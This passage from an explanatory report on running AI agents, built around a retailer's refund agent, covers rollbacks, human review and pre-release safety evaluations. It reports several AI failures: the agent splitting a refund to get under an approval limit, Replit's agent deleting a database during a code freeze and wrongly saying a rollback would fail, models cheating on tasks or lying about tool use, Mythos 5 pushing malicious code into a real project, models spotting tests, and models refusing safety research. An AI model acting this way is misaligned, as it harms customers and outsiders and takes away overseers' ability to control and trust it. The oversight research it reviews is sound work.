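score(v) = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

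Another model reorders the best candidates and selects one. In tests based on LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, this procedure chose the right version in only 20.5% of cases. On MemoryAgentBench, where the memory changes in a series of updates, the paper reports 33.4% in one place and 39.4% in another, because its table and text disagree. The test requests contained no dates or version numbers. The retailer would usually know when the faulty run happened, so it should select the snapshot by time or identifier.

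Su and colleagues also tested whether an agent could answer questions as though the later conversations had never happened. The table shows the results for one of three models, Qwen2.5-7B. LoCoMo's F1 score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Method | LoCoMo, F1 | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later information | 2.8% | 1.2% |
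| Give it the full history and the same instruction | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| Search the memory for relevant entries | 27.1% | 34.2% |
| Restore a snapshot with ChronoMem | 38.5% | 55.1% |

Restoring a snapshot worked best for all three models, as expected, because a model can't use notes it doesn't receive. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably be better at ignoring information when told to. Su and colleagues also had to adapt both benchmarks, because neither included rollbacks. The results are good evidence for removing unwanted notes instead of telling the agent to disregard them, but they don't show how often the method would succeed in a company.

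Restoring an earlier memory snapshot also deletes any correct information the agent has stored since, such as a new address that a customer gave it an hour after it wrote the faulty note. Rolling back individual entries, which Google's Vertex AI service allows, avoids this but may leave other notes that the agent derived from the faulty one. ChronoMem deletes the later versions, so the retailer should copy them before a rollback if it still wants to find out what the agent had remembered.

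### Reversing what the agent has done

Neither kind of rollback changes the customer's bank account. Su and colleagues exclude effects on outside services from ChronoMem's scope, and Ge and colleagues make a similar point about software that restores an agent to an earlier step of its run. The retailer has to reverse those effects separately, by restoring a snapshot of the affected system or taking new actions that offset the old ones.

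A database snapshot is a copy of all records at a particular time. If the agent deletes 500 orders at 14:00 and the last snapshot is from 13:00, the retailer can recover the orders but loses every change that customers and employees made in between, unless it has a separate record of those changes. Restoring a snapshot from before 10:14 would remove the two refunds on order 114 from the retailer's records but not from the bank's, so the retailer's books would also be wrong.

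For payments, a compensating transaction is usually better. This is a new action that offsets an earlier one and leaves both in the records, such as a refund of the second charge when the agent has charged a customer twice. When a run contains several dependent actions, the retailer should normally reverse the last one first. If the agent reserved a replacement machine and then booked a courier for it, staff should cancel the courier before releasing the machine. The execution log shows the order of the actions and the payment numbers.

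| Action by the agent | Best available reversal | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an address before dispatch | Restore the old address | The record of the change |
| Deleted a customer record | Restore it from a backup | Any gap since the backup |
| Refunded too much | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the customer refuses |
| Sent out a parcel | Recall it or arrange a return | Shipping costs and delay |
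| Sent an email with a wrong promise | Send a correction | The customer has read the promise and may rely on it |
| Gave an address to the wrong caller | None | The caller knows the address |

Reversing an action is not always the right response. If the coffee machine in order 114 really was broken, the customer was entitled to her 350 euros, and staff can approve the refund afterwards. They should still search the logs for every run of version 3.2 in which the refunds on an order exceeded 200 euros without approval, because some of those customers may not have been entitled to the money.

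An agent can be wrong about what is reversible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted his production database. It did so during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. In his own post, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked.

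The agent's statement was just model output, and Lemkin could have lost his data by believing it. According to a description quoted in The Stack, which was a better source, Replit's rollback covers database changes, edits by the user or the AI, and the context of the conversation with the AI. Such a broad rollback is convenient after a deletion, but it could also remove later work and part of the evidence, so it is safer to export the conversation and the log first.

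Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. NDTV reports that he also mentioned one-click restoration from backups and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Separating the databases is the most important of these measures because it removes the agent's access to the live data, whereas the code freeze depended on the agent following an instruction. A backup helps only if it covers the system the agent can reach. In a post about recovering from AI errors, Jack Vanlightly discusses the Replit case and another incident a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

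A company can make some actions easier to reverse by delaying them. It can hold emails for ten minutes before sending them, or mark records as deleted but keep them for 30 days. If the retailer's refunds went out together at 18:00, a program could add up the day's payments for each order at 17:00 and stop both refunds on order 114. But the customer with the broken kettle would have to wait until the evening for her 60 euros, or until the next day if she wrote after the cut-off.

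## How well people review agents in practice

The retailer can log every run of its refund agent and keep a complete version history, but these records won't help if nobody reads the log or if the reader sees nothing wrong with two refunds of 175 euros. How many faults reviewers miss matters as much as how many the agent makes.

### Four conditions for an effective review

A review leads to a correction only if the reviewer has the right information, reads it, judges it correctly and has the power to act on it.

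- The information may be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a participant who had an agent order a pizza and side dishes. The log said the agent had put three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.
- Nobody may read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where the share of proposed changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as AI tools spread.
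- The reader may misjudge it. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.
- The reader may be unable to act. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave an agent the task of buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars. Its plan put both transactions into one step, and the software could carry out only one action per step. Participants who could intervene only during execution had no way to add the missing transaction.

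The chance that a review corrects a fault is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(corrected) = P(informed) × P(read) × P(recognised) × P(able to act)

Suppose the retailer's log contains the relevant facts in 95% of faulty runs, staff read 2% of all runs, they recognise 80% of the faults they read about, and they can correct 90% of those. They will then correct 1.4% of the faulty runs. Training them to recognise every fault would raise this to only 1.7%, while reading ten times as many runs would raise it to 13.7%.

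### What companies do

Many companies rely on people to check their agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected survey responses on 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checks, 52% used a language model as a grader and 42% used fixed rules. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

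These figures come from small groups that the researchers recruited largely through events and professional networks. Even if the 31 respondents were a random sample, the true share using human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The survey also didn't measure how many faults those checks catch. A limit of ten steps can't be relied on to prevent faults either, since the agent split the refund on order 114 in only eight.

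Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed only programmers in the more recent *From Delegation to Action Approval*, but asked in more detail what they check. They questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. The retailer's staff would make a similar mistake if they read the agent's closing message to the customer but not the refund calls.

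In a survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices reported approving actions without close review more often than those who did not. Careless approval may lead to incidents, or heavy users may both approve more actions carelessly and encounter more incidents. The survey results can't establish which explanation is right, and they depend on people describing their own habits accurately.

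Public software projects keep partial records of what reviewers did. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, that agents had written for popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, although a maintainer may have read a change without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it.

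### Checking an agent's plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested whether human checks improve an agent's results, using 248 participants in four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Every participant worked on the same six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent's original plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three.

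Participants also said whether they trusted each plan. Those who couldn't edit the plans were right about half the time, as they would have been if they had trusted every plan without reading it. They trusted correct plans in 81% to 97% of cases, depending on the task and group, but distrusted flawed ones in only 3% to 21%.

Editing improved one of the flawed plans, for the currency transactions, but made all three correct plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5.0 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8. Overall, the agent completed 54% of tasks correctly without human involvement and 56% when participants could both edit the plan and correct its actions. The difference is not significant.

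Correcting individual actions was more useful when the fault became visible during execution. In a travel task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among participants who could not edit the plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct the agent's actions.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. A newer model would probably write better plans, so reviewers would have fewer faults to find, but they wouldn't necessarily be better at finding the ones that remained. The participants were also online workers whose only financial stake was a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The retailer's staff should know its refund policy better than these participants knew their tasks.

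Their trust in flawed plans is consistent with the automation bias that the AI Act requires providers to address. A reviewer with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. But the experiment did not also present the same plans as a person's work, so it can't show how much of the trust came from the plans' source and how much from their plausible wording.

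### Reading an agent's log

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people who used or reviewed an agent that operates a web browser, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once and could follow the agent's steps in a log with screenshots. The agent made a mistake that the participant didn't correct, and the final result was wrong, in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. Participants found the logs long and repetitive.

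The second study tested shorter summaries of finished runs. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

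With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. By contrast, *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that 20 participants answered questions about ten recorded runs of coding agents more accurately and quickly with a visual display of the logs than with the ordinary text log. However, the questions directed them to a particular part of the run or type of problem, whereas the retailer's reviewer must first notice that something is wrong.

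The retailer could make this easier by showing the order's total refunds next to the 200-euro limit. The total would come from the payment system rather than the log, because displaying a false log entry clearly would make reviewers more likely to believe it.

### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone does not prove that the users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

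Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a classifier decides which actions to allow. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

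Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. The announcement doesn't say how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test. But the 13.6% detection rate is so low that people could do much better in real use and still miss many dangerous commands.

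The decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, a program that learns from these approvals which actions to allow automatically could allow actions that people don't want.

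People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains that experienced users step in when something seems unusual. This may be a better use of their attention than approving every command, but the figures don't show how many faults users missed or whether they stepped in before an action took effect.

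### When the amount of work doubles

He and colleagues studied what happened to review at the software company as AI increased output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed changes per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of changes proposed per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

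The total number of changes grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Human reviewers continued to approve about half of all changes without commenting. The share of changes that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

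The amount of work without human review grew more than the change in percentages suggests. For every 100 changes proposed in the earlier period, about 310 were proposed in a period of the same length at the end. The number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

The usual signs of poor quality hardly changed. Developers merged 85% of proposed changes, down from 91%, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. This is good news for the company, but it does not show whether review remained as effective.

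The merge rate can stay high because reviewers approve faulty changes. A reversal happens only if someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Some faults, such as code that is hard to maintain, may not cause trouble for months.

Better work by the authors can also hide worse work by the reviewers. If a share f of proposed changes contains faults and reviewers catch a share c of them, the share of all proposed changes that get through with faults is

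f × (1 − c)

If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the faults, faults in 4% of all changes get through. If the AI tools improve so that only 5% of changes are faulty, but reviewers catch only 20% of those, 4% still get through. The company would see no change in quality even though its reviewers had become much less effective. It would discover the problem only when the tools started making more mistakes.

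The study contains some evidence that review did not collapse. After the target was set, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. However, bug fixes per developer grew faster than changes overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old or new faults. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out hidden harms.

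The retailer has even less reason to trust a steady complaint rate, because customers rarely complain about a split refund.

### Choosing which runs to read

A company whose agents complete many runs cannot have people review them all. At 10,000 runs a day and three minutes per run, review takes 500 hours a day, which requires about 83 people each reading for six hours.

Suppose 1% of the runs, or 100 a day, are faulty. The company can have people review a random sample, the high-risk runs, or the runs that a language model flags after screening them all. For the table, suppose also that the high-risk group has 300 runs, 40 of them faulty, and that the model flags 80% of faulty runs and 5% of sound ones.

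| Selection | Runs to read | Reading time | Faulty runs included | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 10 hours | 2 on average | Most individual faults, especially rare kinds |
| By risk | 300 | 15 hours | 40 | Faults in cases that nobody considered risky |
| By a model | 575 | 29 hours | 80 | Faults that the model does not recognise |

Random sampling finds few faults, and on 13% of days the sample would contain none. But it can estimate the overall failure rate without anyone knowing in advance what the faults look like. A single day's sample gives only a rough estimate, since two faults in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

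Choosing what to review by risk makes better use of reviewers' time if the company understands its risks. Software teams already seem to do this. In projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Giving tests lower priority is understandable, but a faulty test can let later faults through. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it read only runs with a refund call above 200 euros, because it would miss any refund split into calls of 200 euros or less.

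A screening model checks every run, but the company has to pay people to review its false alarms, which make up 495 of the 575 flagged runs in the example. The model can also miss the same errors as the agent, and it will miss a split refund if it checks only one payment at a time. As with the automatic log checks in the tests described earlier, its detection rate on known faults may not hold for new ones.

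The three methods work better together. Pan and colleagues describe teams that have a language model rate its confidence in each response, send the low-confidence cases to experts and randomly sample the rest. Only the random sample can reveal what the model misses. In the example, 20 of the 9,425 runs that the model did not flag are faulty. A daily sample of 200 unflagged runs would usually contain no faulty ones, but a month of daily samples would contain about 13.

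All these figures count the faulty runs that reach a reviewer, including those the reviewer fails to recognise as faulty. A company can measure what share of faults its reviewers catch by placing known faults among the runs, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking this rate together with the length of the queue, the time spent on each case and the number of approvals per hour. If there is more work than reviewers can handle, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers may meet their targets only by approving cases faster.

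### Approving only a few actions

Human approval may still work for a few important actions, even though requiring it for every action has had poor results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and having people review actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have serious effects. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

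Some of the evidence supports this approach. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of requests for individual actions, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But a user may reject a plan because it doesn't match what they wanted, which is easier to notice than a dangerous command. Anthropic's testers also did better early in a session, when they had seen fewer requests. Even then they caught only about one dangerous command in six, so requests need to be better as well as fewer.

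A useful approval request shows what the action will do and whether anyone can reverse it. For a refund, staff should see the order's value, all earlier refunds, the customer's complaint and the relevant policy. They also need to be able to refuse the payment, change the amount or stop the agent, and their manager should not judge them by how many requests they clear in an hour.

If 2% of the 10,000 daily runs needed approval, staff would receive 200 requests a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take ten hours, which two people could handle. None of the studies above tests such an arrangement directly, so the company should include some known faults among the requests to see whether the reviewers catch them. It also has to make sure that the right cases reach the reviewers, because they can't stop a split refund that never produces a request.

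## How the practice compares with evaluation elsewhere

The retailer tests its refund agent to find out whether that one configured agent handles the retailer's own cases well enough to release. AI laboratories, public institutes and regulated industries also use simulation, logs and version control, but their practices differ from the retailer's in six respects: whether they test an agent or a model, what they want to find out, where the cases come from, how rare the failures are, how independent the tester is, and what becomes public.

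A laboratory doesn't know which instructions and tools its customers will add to a model, so it tests mainly for behaviour that would be undesirable in almost any product, such as inventing the result of a tool call. A good score on these tests doesn't show whether the retailer's agent will respect the 200-euro limit. The retailer's refund scenarios don't show whether the model would help with a crime or attack another company, because they give it no opportunity to do either.

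Some laboratories also let outsiders test their models. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR began to measure the length of software tasks the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The developer still controls what an outside evaluator can see, but the evaluator can publish unfavorable findings, whereas a retailer's test results may be seen only by the team that wants to release the agent.

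### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method begins with real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in five steps.

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
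3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Language models grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders assess the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools, in about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversations took place between August 2025 and March 2026, and all came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and software that accesses the models directly, so these forecasts don't cover agents like the retailer's.

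To measure how far a forecast is from the real rate, they divide the larger of the two by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / real rate, real rate / forecast)

The error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. If the forecast is 10 bad replies per 100,000 and the real rate is 15, the error is 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, gives a median error of 1.5. The table shows two forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were close and two that were not, in cases per 100,000 replies.

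| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that the automated audit would have caught it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

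### How much better the forecasts were

OpenAI's established method tests models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with Deployment Simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the established method did so in seven (54%).

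The difference comes from only five cases, three of which concern extremist content. In those three, neither the old nor the new model produced extremist content in response to the difficult prompts, so the older method predicted no change and was scored as wrong. This is a real weakness of the older method, but it also means the 38-point gap is less general than it sounds. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, Deployment Simulation was right 20 times and the older method 16 times.

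An even simpler method is to forecast that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation came closer than this forecast to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so OpenAI can't pick the better method for each one. The simulation is still more useful as a warning, because a forecast of no change can't predict an increase.

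OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before the researchers had looked at the real rates, so those rates could not influence the forecasts. With the March forecasts, the advantage over the older method in estimating rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). It was significant in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error after seeing the results.

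The evidence on evaluation awareness is stronger. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test. Its answer was yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of those from traditional tests. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about tests or oversight at similar rates in real and simulated conversations, within a factor of 2.6.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI therefore still uses tests designed to provoke serious failures.

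OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) included forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI used the same method to simulate GPT-5.5, which was already in use, the median error was only 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. To learn from its forecasts, a company has to keep using the old measurement procedure until it has the real results.

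### Simulating the tools as well

A chat reply may need no outside information, but an agent's next step often depends on what a tool returns. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat old tasks on live systems, because it might delete or disclose something. For its coding agent, it therefore has another language model write the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI's own employees and gave the model that played the tools four aids:

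- the original run, so that identical calls could get identical results;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many commands;
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A language model judge then received a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator and the judge both used GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might tell the two continuations apart more often.

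When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use. This shows that the environment was realistic for a model already in use, but not that the method can forecast how a new agent will behave, particularly if that agent takes a path so different that the original run is no longer much help.

### Public conversations as a substitute

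Outside testers can't normally obtain a laboratory's private user conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Five newer OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations.

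The misbehaviour rates obtained using WildChat conversations were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real ones, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that is not done, than for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few of the long tasks with tools where such failures tend to occur.

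Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four laboratories. Eleven of these models appeared in an earlier ranking based on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Ordinary conversations may therefore provide some evidence of how models behave in serious situations. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that both rankings may largely reflect common faults such as made-up facts.

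### What a smaller company could copy

The retailer's agent handles 100,000 cases a year, or about 8,300 a month. Before releasing version 3.2, the retailer could have tested it by replaying one month of logged conversations. If the new version split refunds in 1.2% of cases, as in the earlier staged-release example, the replay would have produced about 100 split refunds without sending customers any money. A single new reply might not have shown the fault, so the retailer would have needed mock tools to let each run continue through the order lookup and both payments.

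The retailer could also copy the practice of writing down a forecast and checking it after the release, which doesn't require a particular number of cases. Nubank does something similar when it states in advance what a new version should improve. If the retailer had forecast that 1% of refunds would need correction and later found 3%, it would know that its simulation was too optimistic and could look for the reason.

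The retailer can't match the sample size used elsewhere. If a month of replayed cases contains no instance of a fault, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 2,800. A full year would lower the limit to about 1 in 33,000, but many of those conversations would involve old products and policies. Rates of rare faults are also hard to compare between versions. A fault that affects 10 in 100,000 cases would appear about ten times in a year of replayed cases, but the count could easily range from four to 17 by chance, so the retailer might not notice if a new version doubled the rate.

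A replay also can't show how customers would respond if the new agent asked different questions. A company introducing its first agent has no earlier agent conversations to replay. It could use customers' exchanges with human staff, but people may write differently to a machine. Since the logs contain personal data, a company needs a legal basis for reusing them, even if it removes the names.

### Looking for sabotage

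Public institutes look for behaviour that may never have occurred in real use, so they can't rely on old conversations alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would secretly sabotage AI safety research when working as research assistants in an AI laboratory (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

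The researchers adapted Petri, in which one language model simulates both the user and the tools. If the tested model refuses or shows suspicion, the simulating model can return to an earlier point and try another approach. The procedure therefore searches for failures and does not estimate how often they would happen in ordinary work. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, the tested model's independence and whether the research would alter that model.

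The tests confirmed no sabotage. The automatic grader flagged a few runs, but people who read a sample of them judged all of those to be false alarms. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example with research that would make models less autonomous. In one case outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for the study because the research involved deception.

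Souly and colleagues also tested how realistic their simulation was. They summarised tasks that the institute's staff had given to Claude Code, ran the same tasks in the simulation, and asked models to distinguish the real records from the simulated ones. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could more easily recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests because those tasks were unusually sensitive, which a more convincing imitation of the software would not change.

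The retailer has an easier job because its agent handles refund requests every day. It could check its own simulation with the same procedure, by having a model try to distinguish logged conversations from simulated ones and then correcting the features that reveal which are simulated.

The study found no sabotage, but this is limited evidence that the models would not commit it. A model might commit sabotage only when confident that nobody would notice, and the tests covered a small range of research. The institute also could not read GPT-5's reasoning. All four models are now old, so the study's method is more useful today than its result.

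### Rebuilding an incident in simulation

In July 2026, the institute discovered that models in its security tests had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why. During the incident, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

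The researchers condensed the record of the incident into a summary of the model's work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it directly about the situation. The retailer could run a similar counterfactual replay on order 114.

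With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

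For the retailer, asking its agent about a rule is a poor substitute for testing whether the agent follows it. The agent may correctly explain that staff must approve a 350-euro refund, yet still split one into smaller refunds when it is trying to resolve a request in one contact.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 invented security exercises in which earlier attempts had already failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The exercises were designed to make this tempting, so the figures are not estimates of how often the models would do it in real use.

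The results are harder to interpret when models recognise the simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models suspected more often than Mythos 5 did that someone was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models have become safer or have just become better at recognising such tests.

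How GPT-6 Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on what is tested. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In the institute's exercises, Astra attempted an attack more than four times as often as Sol. The results are compatible because the first test covers ordinary programming work and the second is a difficult security exercise. A company that read only one of them would get a misleading impression of which model is safer.

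The institute discussed its findings with Anthropic, which published a separate analysis, and is giving METR access to the records for an independent review. This is considerably more outside scrutiny than a business agent normally gets after an incident, although the institute was partly investigating a failure of its own tests. Järviniemi and colleagues note that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were also involved in incidents with real targets in 2026, some of them caused by misconfigured test environments.

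### Algorithmic trading in the EU

Financial firms had to control fast automatic actions long before companies had AI agents. In the EU, Article 17 of the MiFID II directive and Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 apply to firms whose software decides on details of an order, such as its price or timing, with little or no human involvement. Among other things, a firm must:

- test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before it deploys or substantially updates it, and have a person designated by senior management authorise the release;
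- set limits in advance on the value and number of orders, the positions the algorithm may take and the markets it may use;
- record every material change to the software, including when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event concerned;
- compare its own trading logs with the records of trading venues and other outside parties;
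- have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

A business can build all of these for an agent, but no general law requires it to, and many agents lack at least some of them. The retailer's version history, for example, might show that someone added "resolve in one contact" but not who approved it. Trading firms must also limit how often a strategy can repeat automatically, and the software has to disable the system at that limit until a designated employee switches it on again. If the retailer had allowed only one automatic refund per order, the second payment of 175 euros on order 114 would have waited for staff.

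Like a rollback, the kill function doesn't undo completed actions, such as trades. It works in trading because an order may wait in the market before anyone accepts it, and can be cancelled during that time. A refund call often takes effect at once, so a kill function would be of little use to the retailer unless the retailer first added a delay to refunds.

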